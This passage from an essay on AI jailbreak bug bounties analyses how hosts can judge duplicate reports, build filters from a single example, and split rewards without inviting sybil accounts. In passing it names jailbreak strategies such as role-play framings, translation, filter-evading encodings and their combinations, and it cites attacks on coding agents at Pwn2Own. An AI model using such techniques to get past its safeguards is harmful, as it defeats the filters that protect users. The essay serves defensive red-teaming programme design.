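Damianakis and Psounis tried this on their 4,663 attacks and compared the resulting groups with their technique labels. An ordinary embedding model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.51 when they instructed it to represent how an attack was built. Within one benchmark, two attacks with the same set of techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time, but so did 39% of pairs with different sets. Attacks with the same techniques from different benchmarks shared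 a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The embeddings apparently reflected each benchmark's writing style. Bounty reports also come from people with different styles, so this test could easily separate two people's reports of the same idea and group one person's reports of different ideas.

The remaining test keeps the logic of the software rule. The host builds a mitigation from report A alone and tries report B against it. If B stops working, B is a duplicate. *Rapid Response* (2024) provides some evidence that one example can be enough for this. Peng, Michael and colleagues took six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each. They trained a filter on the imitations and set it to refuse about as many harmless requests as before. With one real example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of new prompts that used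 those strategies by an average of 99.6% across three models. For unseen variants, such as prompts with translated or misspelled words, the average cut was 93.6%.

The study dates from 2024, and its filter was trained on all six strategies together. The results suggest that a fix can cover variants of a strategy, but they don't show whether a fix for one strategy leaves the others working. A host needs to know both, because a filter that blocks unrelated jailbreaks will make them look like duplicates. A filter that searched for text patterns did well on the original strategies, but its performance dropped more on the variants than the trained filter's did, so a host using it would pay for some variants that a host using the trained filter would reject. The rules should state which kind of mitigation the host will build, how much of B's success it must remove, and how many harmless requests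 it may refuse.

The order of filing can also change the result. Suppose Ana has a general technique and a narrow version of it that works in only one language. If she files the general version first, fixing it blocks both, and she earns one $10,000 reward. If she files the narrow version first, fixing it leaves the general one working, so both reports count as new and she earns $20,000. When one finder files related reports, the host should run the test in both directions and count a single flaw if fixing either one blocks the other.

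### Six reports and four answers

Suppose a host receives these reports in this order, all of which meet its win condition:

1. A role-play framing in English.
2. The same text with a few words changed.
3. The same text translated into Portuguese.
4. A different role-play framing, which another finder wrote independently.
5. A familiar way of encoding a request so that filters miss it.
6. A combination of role-play and encoding.

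The host pays $10,000 for each flaw and divides the money within each group of duplicate reports. The groupings below are illustrative and reflect the typical errors of each test.

| Test | Reports counted as duplicates of one another | Flaws | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 1 and 2 | 5 | $50,000 |
| Same set of techniques | 1, 2 and 4 | 4 | $40,000 |
| Close embeddings | 1, 2 and 3; also 5 and 6 | 3 | $30,000 |
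| Same fix | 1, 2, 3 and 4; also 5 and 6 | 2 | $20,000 |

The technique test counts the translation as separate because Damianakis and Psounis list switching languages as a technique. Comparing embeddings puts report 4 in its own group because its finder writes differently, and it groups reports 5 and 6 together because both are mostly encoded text. In the last row, a filter trained on report 1 stops every role-play version, and a filter trained on report 5 stops the combination.

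The same-fix test seems the best basis for payment, since the host is buying information it can use to protect the model. It is also the most expensive test, so the host should use the others to identify doubtful cases and reserve it for those. The host can use embeddings to find the ten closest earlier reports for someone to read, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

Combinations like the one in report 6 will be common. The median attack that Damianakis and Psounis labelled used three techniques. Their 34 techniques make 561 possible pairs, so at $10,000 a pair, a host could owe $5.61 million for combinations of techniques it already knew. A sensible rule would pay for a combination only if it still works after the host fixes both parts.

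### Splitting and false duplicate labels

Hosts pay more under a narrow definition of a flaw than under a broad one, so finders and hosts have reason to prefer different definitions. In the example, the finders could honestly claim $50,000 under the wording test while the host honestly offered $20,000 under the same-fix test. Naming the test in advance settles that dispute, but both sides can still cheat. A finder can disguise one flaw as several, and a host can falsely say it already knew about a new flaw, then fix it without paying.

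The host's version is harder to detect, because a finder normally can't see earlier reports. False duplicates are also hard to notice among genuine ones. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of submissions to bug bounties are duplicates. A host with 35 genuine duplicates among 100 submissions could mislabel five new findings and stay within that range. If the bounty for each was $10,000, the host would save $50,000.

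Some finders suspect hosts of tricks like this. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 finders in software bounties to rate 16 challenges. Duplicates ranked near the top, below unresponsive hosts and disappointing decisions. The team also interviewed 24 finders. Sixteen recalled disagreeing with a host's evaluation, sometimes over whether a report was a duplicate, and five thought companies might trick finders to avoid paying. Four regarded duplicates as unavoidable. Interviewees discussed only some of the topics, so these counts don't show how common the complaints are, and they don't prove that hosts cheat.

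Hosts also complain about duplicates. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), four maintainers described receiving repeat reports even after they had dealt with the issue. One thought the best response was to ignore duplicates. Ignoring them saves time, but a finder who gets no reply cannot tell whether the host is overworked or dishonest.

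Code4rena's payout formula counts all of one finder's reports in a duplicate group as a single report. This removes the reward for splitting a flaw across several reports when the judge groups them correctly, but it doesn't help if the finder has disguised them well enough to pass as different flaws.

Partial credit can make the remaining decisions less harsh. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, a judge can give a weaker duplicate 25%, 50% or 75% of a normal share, for example because the finder missed the flaw's most severe consequence. An AI host might pay 25% for a variant that gets an answer to one more question on its list. But if Ana could earn that for variants of her own flaw, four of them would earn her another $10,000, doubling her reward. The host should therefore give partial credit only for variants of a flaw someone else reported, and even then it has to guard against Ana filing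 under another name.

A cap per technique limits the cost when triage fails to catch duplicates. If a host pays at most $20,000 per quarter for role-play attacks, fifty disguised variants of one attack can't cost it more than that. But once payments reach the cap, an honest finder with an original role-play attack has no financial reason to report it until the next quarter. Finders would also argue that their attacks belonged to some other technique. The host could exempt any attack that still works after it has fixed the ones reported earlier, so that the cap doesn't discourage the most useful reports.

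### Committing to a list of known issues

A host can show that it is not inventing known issues by committing to a list of them before the programme opens. It can keep the list secret by publishing only the list's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Unlike a fuzzy hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single letter of the file changes. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

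The host writes one entry for each known flaw, including a working prompt, the model version and the transcripts. It adds a long random number to each entry and publishes a hash of the two together. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing an entry's text and checking the guess against the hash. If the host later rejects Ana's report as already known, it shows her the matching entry and its random number, and she computes the hash herself. If her hash matches one that the host published before she filed, the host must already have had that entry when she filed.

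The host can add hashes as its staff find more flaws. It can also publish a hash of each report on the day it arrives, which would let it prove that Ben filed before Ana. If independent parties kept dated copies of the hashes, the host could not quietly change the record.

A matching hash proves when the host wrote an entry, but not that the entry describes Ana's flaw. An entry that said only "role-play attacks" would match far too many reports. So the host should apply the same duplicate test to the entry's working prompt as it would to an earlier report.

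A host could also fill its list with thousands of machine-written variants. Requiring every entry to meet the win condition would make that harder, and an outside reviewer could check a sample. Publishing the number of entries would help finders too, because someone who learns that a host already knows of 500 working jailbreaks may decide to work on a different bounty.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because showing Ana an entry gives her another working jailbreak, possibly with dangerous answers attached. Her non-disclosure agreement offers some protection in a private programme, but in a public one the host would do better to show the entry to a neutral adjudicator, who could confirm the match and the date for her.

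### Who decides, and what the finder learns

Code4rena lets its hosts give their view on whether reports are duplicates, but the decision belongs to judges, who receive a share of the prize pool. An AI developer could hire outside judges on similar terms, as long as their fee did not rise with the number of rejections and the developer could not replace them partway through. For a biology programme, the judges would also need to be expert and trusted enough to handle the answers, so there may be very few candidates.

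A bounty platform can mediate instead, but it generally cannot overrule the host. Of the finders whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, eight viewed platform mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Four thought that platforms favour the companies that pay them. Finders would have the same suspicion of any adjudicator who depends on one developer for most of their income.

Explaining a rejection costs less than hiring an adjudicator. Each rejection should identify the earlier report or list entry, give its date and name the test that linked it to the new report. Four of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said it reassured them when a host added them to the original report, even without a reward. But the host should withhold details such as exactly how close Ana's prompt came to counting as new, because she could use them to reword it until it qualified. The adjudicator can still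 see the full measurements.

Appeals over duplicates need slightly different rules from appeals over grading, because reclassifying one report can change what several people earn. Code4rena gives the host and certified finders 48 hours after preliminary judging to raise concerns, including about duplicates the judge missed, and then the decision is final. An ongoing programme could open a similar window after each decision and pay when it closes, so it never has to ask for money back. The window should start only when the finder has received the reasons for the decision, and 48 hours is probably too short if the finder has to rerun a jailbreak many times.

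### Flaws that stay open or come back

Refusing to pay for duplicates seems fairest when the host fixes the flaw promptly after the first report. Six of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed blamed duplicates on hosts that were slow to patch. Delays in fixing software may be getting worse. According to HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026*, the backlog of valid, unresolved reports rose by 131%, even though the time to resolve critical flaws fell by 61%. A jailbreak could stay open even longer if the host has to retrain its model to fix it.

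Finders keep rediscovering the same flaw. If three people a month each spend 20 hours on it, they will lose 360 hours in half a year, and the host will get 18 confirmations for free. A private programme can warn participants about known techniques, but if the warning were public, attackers would also learn which ones still work.

A deadline would share the cost more fairly. The host might treat a flaw as known for 90 days, then pay 25% of the usual reward for only the next report of it. This would encourage the host to fix the flaw quickly, but it would also give Ana a reason to have Ben report her old jailbreak on day 91. The temptation is limited because the payout would be $2,500, and the host can remove it by fixing the flaw within the 90 days.

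Code4rena's judges usually treat an issue from an earlier audit as known, especially if the host acknowledged it and chose not to fix it. But they can accept a new report of a persisting issue if the host confirmed it and could reasonably be expected to have fixed it. An AI host could adopt both rules. It would pay nothing for a risk it had already accepted on its committed list, but it would pay again if it announced a fix and the old jailbreak still worked. The acceptance would have to predate the report, so that a host couldn't wait for a report before accepting the risk.

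When a fix is only partial, the reward for getting around it needs to be graduated. Suppose a fix cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%, a drop of 55 percentage points. Ana then finds a variant that works 40% of the time. This restores 35 of the 55 points, so the host could pay her 35/55 of the full $10,000 reward, or about $6,364. If Ben later reports a variant that works 60% of the time, he restores the other 20 points and earns the remaining $3,636.

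Because the host measures each report against the best success rate anyone has reported since the fix, Ana gains nothing by filing a weak version first. A version at 20% followed by one at 40% would earn her the same $6,364 in total. She might still hold back a stronger version until after the next fix, when the host resets the scale. The host also needs enough test runs to avoid paying for random differences between measurements.

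When a host releases a new model, it has to decide again which reports count as duplicates, because a jailbreak that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Before release, the host should rerun its archive of past jailbreaks and add those that work to its committed list for the new model. Any old jailbreak that works but isn't on the list should earn a full reward, even if the host already paid for it on an earlier model, which gives the host a reason to retest.

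To apply that rule, the host must know what the finder tested. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed it, but most reporting systems ask only for the model's name. A technique might fail on a company's website and work through a coding tool that uses the same model. If the two products share a filter, one fix should cover both, so they have one flaw. If each has its own filter, they would have two flaws under Intigriti's rule.

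Finders will probably save old jailbreaks for release day and submit every one that still works. Finders with fast scripts would win most of those rewards, and the host would pay each time for a flaw it could have found in its own archive.

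## Dividing a reward when several people report the same flaw

Once the host decides that several reports describe the same flaw, it has to divide the reward among them. Suppose Ana finds a flaw worth $10,000 that other people have probably found too. The payout rule affects whether she reports it, how quickly she files, and how carefully she writes her report. It also determines whether she can earn more by filing the same flaw again from a second account.

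### Four payout rules

Most hosts pay only the first report, so Ana gains nothing by reporting the flaw again from a second account. But the rule also encourages her to file quickly, perhaps too quickly. If she thinks Ben might file tonight, she will send in one working transcript instead of spending another day measuring how often her jailbreak works. The host can limit this by dating each report from the moment it contains everything the win condition requires.

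Paying only the first report also discourages work on common flaws. If Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that someone has already reported her jailbreak, a $10,000 reward is worth only $3,000 to her on average. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models hackers who compete for such rewards, and each hacker in the model puts in less effort as more rivals look for the same type of flaw.

A host could instead pay the full reward to everyone who reports the flaw. Nobody would need to rush, and people would report common flaws as readily as rare ones. But Ana could collect $50,000 by filing from five accounts. Perfect identity checks wouldn't solve the problem, because she could give the jailbreak to four friends and ask for a cut.

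An equal split limits the cost to $10,000. Ana doesn't need to rush, since her filing date doesn't matter as long as she files before the host closes the group. But she can increase her share by using more accounts. If Ben is the only other finder, a second account raises it from a half to two thirds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) gives the same calculation for a contest that splits $600 equally among qualifying names. With one rival, a contestant who enters under two names gets $400 instead of $300.

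Ben can do the same, and then both waste money on accounts. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) analyses an equal split in which every participant can buy identities at a fixed price. Suppose five finders share $10,000 and each account costs $50. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing their own number of accounts, each finder files 32 copies. Each receives $2,000, spends $1,600 on accounts and keeps $400, and the host has to read 160 reports of one flaw.

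There is a good theoretical case for sharing a single reward if nobody can fake an identity. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who decide whether to pay the cost of a search. The organiser draws the winner at random from everyone who succeeds, so on average the finders share the prize equally. A single prize gives the best chance that somebody finds the object, though it may not be the organiser's best choice once the payout is counted. If a $10,000 reward were split into prizes of $7,000 and $3,000, a sole finder would earn $7,000 instead of $10,000, so fewer people would search.

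The remaining rule splits a total reward that shrinks as the group grows, so filing a copy has a cost. Finders still have no reason to race, but flaws that many people find pay each of them very little. In one of Code4rena's examples, the only finder of a high-risk flaw earns about $4,799, while an ordinary member of a group of 19 earns about $17, an amount for which few people would write a careful report.

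The table shows what Ana would earn from a $10,000 flaw. The last row uses Code4rena's current formula.

| Payout rule | Ana alone, one account | Ana alone, two accounts | Ana and Ben, one account each | Ana with two accounts, Ben with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report only | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 if she files first, otherwise nothing | The same |
| Full reward to each | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
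| Equal split | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $6,667 |
| Shrinking split | $10,000 | $8,500 | $4,250 | $4,817 |

### How Pwn2Own pays for collisions

Pwn2Own is a contest in which people demonstrate attacks on fully updated products in front of the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. The October 2026 contest offers $40,000 for a successful attack on Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents, but excludes jailbreaks that don't cross a security boundary. If several people register for the same target, the organiser draws their order at random, and the first to succeed wins the full prize.

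The random draw removes the race to finish first. If Ana and Ben both arrive with working attacks, each has an even chance of winning, however long ago they found them. On average, the draw gives the same result as an equal split, so it has the same weakness, because someone who entered twice would have two chances to win. Pwn2Own blocks this by allowing one registration per person, team or company and requiring contestants to attend.

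In practice, the organisers have also paid teams later in the order. One team earned $20,000 for an attack on a Canon printer (Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, 2025). The next day, another team attacked the same model in the fifth round and earned $10,000 (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, 2025). Each team also received two points towards the overall title.

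A collision occurs when a contestant uses a flaw that the vendor or the organiser already knows about, often from an earlier entry. The rules let the organiser pay less for it but set no fixed discount. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, two entrants who attacked Claude Code had collisions. One used a flaw from an earlier attempt, and the other used a flaw that someone had already disclosed. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that each earned $20,000 and two points. A successful attack on Codex that day earned $20,000 and four points, so the points reflected the collisions more clearly than the cash did.

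An attack may use several flaws, and only some of them may be known. Childs reported that a contestant in Ireland earned $17,500 for an attack on a Philips smart-lighting hub that used four bugs, even though one was a collision, meaning it was already known. Partial payments like this reduce the risk of spending weeks on an attack without knowing what other contestants have found. But they would be dangerous in an open online programme. If a host paid $20,000 for each collision, Ana could give her jailbreak to Ben, and together they would collect an extra $20,000.

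### Code4rena's formula

Code4rena's early audit contests let anyone enter anonymously, so one person could easily use several accounts. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, describes how the platform responded with a shrinking split. The article appeared on the blog of yAudit, a smart-contract security firm. If n people report a flaw, each receives a share proportional to

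r^(n−1) / n

where r was 0.9 at first and is now 0.85. A high-risk flaw starts with 10 shares and a medium-risk flaw with 3. Dividing by n splits the shares equally, and r^(n−1) shrinks the total as reports accumulate.

At r = 0.9, whether this deters Ana from using a second account depends on whether anyone else has reported the flaw. With a full reward of 1, if she is the only person to report it, she earns 1 with one account and 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 with two, so she loses 10% by adding the second. If Ben has also reported it, from a single account, she earns 0.45 with one account and 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 with two, a gain of 0.09.

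Let p be the chance that Ben reports the flaw. Ana's second account pays on average if the expected gain, p × 0.09, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p) × 0.10, so p must exceed 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%. At r = 0.85, the second account costs Ana 0.15 if Ben doesn't report the flaw. If he does, it raises her earnings from 0.425 to 0.482, a gain of about 0.057. At this value of r, p must exceed 0.15 / 0.207, or about 73%, for the second account to pay on average.

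Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.85 therefore made cheating riskier but did not remove the gain. With m rivals, a second account is profitable whenever r is greater than (m + 2) / (2m + 2). This threshold is 0.75 for one rival and approaches 0.5 as the number of rivals grows. Code4rena would have to lower r to 0.5 to deter second accounts in groups of every size.

Honest finders bear much of the cost when someone reports a flaw twice. When Ana uses a second account at r = 0.85, Ben's payment falls from 0.425 to 0.241 of the full reward, and he loses about three times as much as she gains. Drastic Watermelon gives an example at r = 0.9 with three honest finders and one cheat, where each honest finder's payment drops by 28% if the cheat files twice. The most a cheat could gain on one flaw at r = 0.9 was about 0.124 of the full reward, and the same calculation gives about 0.072 at r = 0.85.

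The yAudit analysis omits a bonus that makes cheating less attractive. Code4rena adds 30% to the share of whichever report the judge selects for the published audit. A sole finder gets that bonus on the full reward, so Ana risks more by filing a copy. Suppose the judge is equally likely to select any report. At r = 0.85, a copy reduces Ana's expected earnings from 1.3 to about 0.98 if she is the only finder, and raises them from 0.489 to 0.530 if she has one rival. The chance of a rival now has to exceed 89% for a copy to increase her expected earnings. If Ana writes much better reports than Ben and would win the bonus anyway, her gain from a second account almost disappears.

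Ana doesn't know whether she has a rival, but the 30–40% duplicate rate in ordinary bug bounties allows a rough estimate of the chance. If 35 of 100 reports are duplicates, the number of reports with a match ranges from 36, when the duplicates all describe one flaw, to 70, when they all come in pairs. A typical report therefore has a 36% to 70% chance of a match. This range includes the 53% threshold, but its upper end is just below 73%.

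Flaws differ, though, and an experienced finder can often tell which ones are obvious. Crowded contests also make it more likely that someone else will report the same flaw. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* analysed about three years of Code4rena results. The number of people credited with findings in each contest nearly doubled, but the smallest group who could have found all the credited flaws stayed the same size. Much of the added effort evidently went into finding the same flaws.

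Other platforms use similar rules. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* give the formula with r = 0.9 and claim that filing from several accounts "does not result in more money". That is false under Code4rena's method of payment whenever someone else reports the same flaw. HackenProof's worked example divides each group's amount by the number of finders a second time. This second division would make a second account unprofitable against one rival if the reward for the flaw were fixed, but the example uses a fixed pool.

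AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* describes a milder rule for contests between AI agents that search for vulnerabilities. A high-severity flaw starts with a weight of 16, which falls by 1 for each duplicate to a minimum of 4 and is then split equally among the accounts that reported it. A second account would cost a sole finder only about 6%. With one rival, it would raise the finder's combined share from 7.5 to 9.3. If the reward per unit of weight is fixed, cheating pays once the chance of a rival exceeds about 35%, which is a low threshold when an operator can run another copy of the same agent.

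### What changes with a fixed prize pool

The 53% and 73% thresholds assume a fixed reward for each flaw. Code4rena instead fixes the total for the contest and divides it among all the shares. When a duplicate shrinks the shares for one flaw, the unspent money goes to everyone who holds shares, including the person who filed the duplicate.

Code4rena's *Historical info* includes the results of an audit with a main pool of 42,500 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The findings earned about 31.4 shares, each worth 1,355 USDC. The only high-risk finding had one finder, who received 13 shares including the bonus, or 17,616 USDC. A second report of the same flaw would have cut the finding's total by 20%, to 10.35 shares. But with fewer shares dividing the pool, each would have been worth more, so the total payment for the finding would have fallen by only 13%, to about 15,319 USDC.

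The effect is greatest in small pools. If Ana's flaw is the only one in the contest and nobody else reports it, she receives the whole pool whether she files once or twice. If one other person reports it, filing twice raises her share from a half to two thirds. The table shows how likely a rival must be before a second account increases her expected payout, ignoring the bonus and assuming that other people found all the other flaws.

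| Value of the other flaws, in full rewards | Threshold at r = 0.9 | Threshold at r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any chance | Any chance |
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 44% | 63% |
| 9 | 49% | 68% |
| No fixed pool | 53% | 73% |

This matters for AI contests, which may produce only a few distinct jailbreaks. A host can avoid the problem by fixing the payment for each flaw in dollars and keeping whatever the shrinking rule leaves unspent. Finders might object that they aren't getting all the advertised prize money, so the host should announce in advance what it will do with the remainder. It could add the money to the next contest, as long as this year's finders can't count on getting it back.

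### The condition for a sybil-proof split

A payout rule is sybil-proof if nobody earns more by reporting a flaw under several identities. Suppose the host pays every report in a group the same amount, and let g(n) be that amount when there are n reports, with g(1) = 1.

Ana has one of the n reports and earns g(n). If she files another, the group grows to n + 1 and she earns 2 × g(n + 1). She gains nothing if 2 × g(n + 1) is no more than g(n), so each added report must at least halve the payment per report. Starting from 1, the most generous payments that meet this condition are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each of n reporters receives

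1 / 2^(n−1)

of the full reward, and the host pays n / 2^(n−1) altogether.

The halving condition also prevents gains from larger numbers of accounts. If Ana submits k reports instead of one, each report earns at most 1/2^(k−1) as much. Because k is never greater than 2^(k−1), her total payment can't increase.

| Reports | Halving rule, each | Halving rule, total | Equal split, each | What each honest finder loses on a $10,000 flaw |
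|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.333 | $833 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $1,250 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.2 | $1,375 |

Under the halving rule, two people who report the same flaw each receive half the reward, as they would in an equal split. Code4rena's formula would pay each of them 42.5%. With three reports, the halving rule still pays slightly more than Code4rena's formula, but with four or more it pays less. Five honest finders would receive $625 each, instead of $2,000 each from an equal split. The halving rule therefore suits difficult flaws that only a few people are likely to find.

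If each added report halves the payments, Ana earns the same whether or not she files a copy from a second account. The same is true of Ben, so he can hurt Ana without losing money. If he files a copy after both of them have reported the flaw, he still earns $5,000 across his two accounts, but her payment falls from $5,000 to $2,500. The host could instead divide the payments by 2.2 for each added report. Two honest finders would then earn $4,545 each, and filing the copy would cost Ben $413.

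A shrinking rule also gives the host a reason to invent duplicates. If two honest people report a $10,000 flaw and the host pretends that a third did too, the host saves $5,000 under the halving rule and $3,333 under an equal split. A host that adopts either rule should therefore let an adjudicator check the size of the group against its dated hashes. That would expose a report the host added later, but the adjudicator would still have to confirm that each finder is real.

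### What published results assume

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that the halving rule pays out the most of any sybil-proof rule in a class that treats all participants alike. They assume that everyone values the reward equally and that neither the organiser nor the participants know how many people will take part. The result holds whether identities are free or costly. Participants in their model only have to show up, but bounty finders must work to find a flaw. The sybil-proof rule that pays out the most is therefore not necessarily the one that gets the most flaws reported.

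For a prize that can't be divided, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest giving it to each of n participants with probability 1/2^(n−1). The average payments are the same as if each participant received that fraction of the prize, but with five reporters there would be a 69% chance that nobody received anything. A bounty host can divide the money, so it has no reason to risk its reputation this way.

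Research on query incentive networks leads to the same condition. In these networks, someone with a question pays people to pass it along until it reaches a person who knows the answer. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) considers rules that pay only the people on the path to that answer. Someone who poses as two people makes the path one step longer. A rule is sybil-proof if each person's payment is at least the total they would get for holding two adjacent positions on the longer path. If every position on a path pays the same, this becomes the halving condition.

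Their rules can also pay different amounts according to position, which suggests an option for bounties that equal payment excludes. Suppose the host orders the reports by filing date and pays report j out of n

a^(n−j) × (1 − a)^(j−1)

of the full reward, for some a between 0.5 and 1. With a = 0.8, two reporters of a $10,000 flaw earn $8,000 and $2,000, and three earn $6,400, $1,600 and $400. The total for three is $8,400, compared with $7,500 under the halving rule. Adding a later copy still never increases anyone's earnings. Setting a = 0.5 gives the halving rule, and raising it towards 1 brings the payments closer to paying only the first report. The higher the value of a, the more money the host pays out, but the stronger the incentive to rush.

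Zanolini and Le study contests in which each entry has to improve on the best public score. They replayed the results of a contest for speeding up a defence against quantum attacks, using its published prize schedule. One contestant would have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by entering existing work under two names, though Zanolini and Le don't claim anybody did so. If the organiser pays for the progress each entry adds, at prices set in advance, a contestant gains nothing by using a second name, as long as scores are exact.

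An exact duplicate adds no progress, so that rule would pay only the first report of a flaw. The rule is more useful when reports differ in strength. For example, a host could pay for each new variant of a partly fixed jailbreak according to how far it restores the jailbreak, and these payments would have the same protection. But Zanolini and Le assume that everyone can see the current best entry. A bounty host keeps its reports secret, so Ana can spend weeks on an improvement that Ben has already filed.

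Fixed budgets have led some researchers to accept weaker guarantees. *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (2024) defines an approximate form of sybil-proofness for rewards of this kind. For Code4rena's formula, a natural measure is the largest factor by which someone can multiply their payment for a flaw by using extra accounts. Outside a fixed pool and without bonuses, that factor is about 3.9 at r = 0.9 and 2.7 at r = 0.85. The largest multiples occur when many people report the same flaw, and the payments are then tiny. For example, at r = 0.85, someone with 19 rivals could raise their payment for a $10,000 flaw from about $23 to $49 by using six accounts instead of one.

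### Collusion between real people

Identity checks can't stop Ana from sharing her jailbreak with Ben, because he is a different person. Suppose Chidi has found it independently and Ben has not. Under an equal split of a $10,000 reward, Ana earns $5,000 if only she and Chidi report it, but she and Ben together earn $6,667 if he reports it too. They can divide the extra $1,667 however they like.

The halving condition removes this joint gain. With n reports, Ana earns g(n). If Ben files a copy, the pair earns 2 × g(n + 1), which is what Ana would have earned by using two accounts herself. If the rule is sybil-proof, that sum can't exceed g(n). In the example, Ana and Ben would share the $5,000 that she could have earned alone. They might still collude for reasons other than money, such as building up Ben's record so he can join a private programme.

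The two papers on query networks find that protection against sybils conflicts with protection against collusion, though they use "collusion" in a different sense, to mean several people posing as one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if everyone on the path receives something, no sybil-proof rule can also prevent groups of three or more from gaining by posing as one person. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) likewise finds that the two protections are incompatible when combined with other basic requirements.

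In a bounty, that kind of collusion is usually harmless. Three people who each found a $10,000 flaw would earn $7,500 altogether under the halving rule, but $10,000 if they filed one report as a team. The host would pay $2,500 more and have two fewer reports to check. It would also lose evidence that three people had found the flaw independently, which suggests attackers might find it too. Code4rena's rules encourage teamwork, and its formula gives even two finders a reason to combine, because filing separately reduces their combined share from 1 to 0.85.

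A host might also want to pay Ana a bonus when Ben says that her work helped him. Zanolini and Le show that this is risky if the host can't distinguish honest credit from credit that Ana gives to her own second account. In that case, the bonus can be no larger than what it would cost her to lie. Otherwise the host must either reward false credit or penalise honest credit.

### Judging during a contest

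Everything so far assumes that Ana has to guess how many other people have found her flaw. Drastic Watermelon calls this uncertainty the biggest obstacle to cheating, but notes that live judging can remove it. Some contests classify reports while entries are still open and tell finders when their report is a duplicate. In such a contest, Ana can file one report, wait for the verdict, and add copies only if she learns that others have reported the same flaw.

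In the article's example, a finder learns that a high-risk flaw has three reports, including their own. At r = 0.9, the finder's single report earns 2.7 shares. Submitting two more copies would raise the finder's total to 3.94 shares, 46% more. At r = 0.85, the increase would be 30%. The 53% and 73% thresholds no longer protect the host, because the finder knows there are rivals.

A host can leak this information in other ways. If it pays Ana $4,250 for a $10,000 flaw while entries are still open, she can work out from the formula that there are two reports. She may also learn from a fix that the host knows about the flaw. Code4rena asks hosts not to fix or disclose flaws before a contest ends, except for the most serious ones reported under a special procedure. An AI host shouldn't leave a dangerous jailbreak open to protect a payout formula. It also has less need to, because new copies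 will fail the win condition once a fix blocks the jailbreak.

Delaying all feedback would prevent these leaks but would be hard on honest finders. Someone who hears nothing for six weeks can't tell whether to improve a report, appeal a decision or move on to another flaw. Drastic Watermelon notes that some platforms have begun to delay judging or disclose only part of the result, and that this causes operational problems.

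The host can ease the trade-off that Drastic Watermelon sees in live judging by giving finders the information they need at once and withholding the information that helps cheats. It can tell Ana within a few days whether her report is valid and what evidence is missing, but not reveal her duplicate status or the size of the group until the group closes. Ana may waste some time improving a report of a flaw that others have found, but she knows that her report counts.

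In an ongoing programme, the host has to choose when to close each group of duplicate reports. It could collect reports in two-week batches, then announce the duplicates and pay everyone in the batch together. Reports would wait a week on average before the batch closed, and later reports of the same flaw would count as known. Longer batches would let more late finders share the reward but delay payment for everyone else. A host that wants to announce duplicates immediately can close a group as soon as it tells any member about the others, so that further copies earn nothing. It can also use a sybil-proof rule, under which knowing the number of rivals doesn't make copying profitable.

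### Combining a payout rule with a chance of detection

A host that rejects the halving rule as too harsh can still deter second accounts if it catches some of them. Suppose Ana loses the whole payment for a flaw if the host discovers her copy. At r = 0.85 and with one rival, she earns $4,250 with one account and $4,817 with two if she isn't caught. The second account lowers her average earnings if the chance of detection is above about 12%. Under an equal split, that chance would have to be above 25%.

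The required chance of detection rises in larger groups, because a cheat can gain proportionately more. With two rivals at r = 0.85, a cheat using two accounts earns $3,071 instead of $2,408, and the host would need to catch about 22% of cheats. These figures count only the payment for that flaw. If the host also banned Ana from future programmes, even a small chance of detection could deter her, provided she couldn't return under another name.

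For a standing bounty where finders report at different times, paying only the first report is probably still the best default. It is sybil-proof, it lets the host announce duplicates immediately, and nobody has to wait for a group to close. In a timed contest, paying only the first report would mostly reward whoever filed on the first morning, so sharing the reward makes more sense. If only two or three people are likely to find each flaw, the halving rule costs honest finders little. For larger groups, a milder formula with a fixed reward per flaw would pay honest finders more, as long as the host can detect enough of the extra accounts. Detecting extra accounts won't help much against collusion, because the copies are filed by different real people.

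## Deciding who may take part and checking that accounts are separate people

Even if the payout rule gives Ana no reason to file copies of a report, she may want a second account for other purposes. The host can deal with most of these purposes by changing whatever makes the extra account useful, which usually costs less than checking everyone's identity.

### What else a second account can gain

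The most obvious gain from a second account is extra attempts. To limit spam, Code4rena lets a new finder file one report per audit, or two if the finder has verified their identity and submitted tax details. Ana could also file two by opening a second account.

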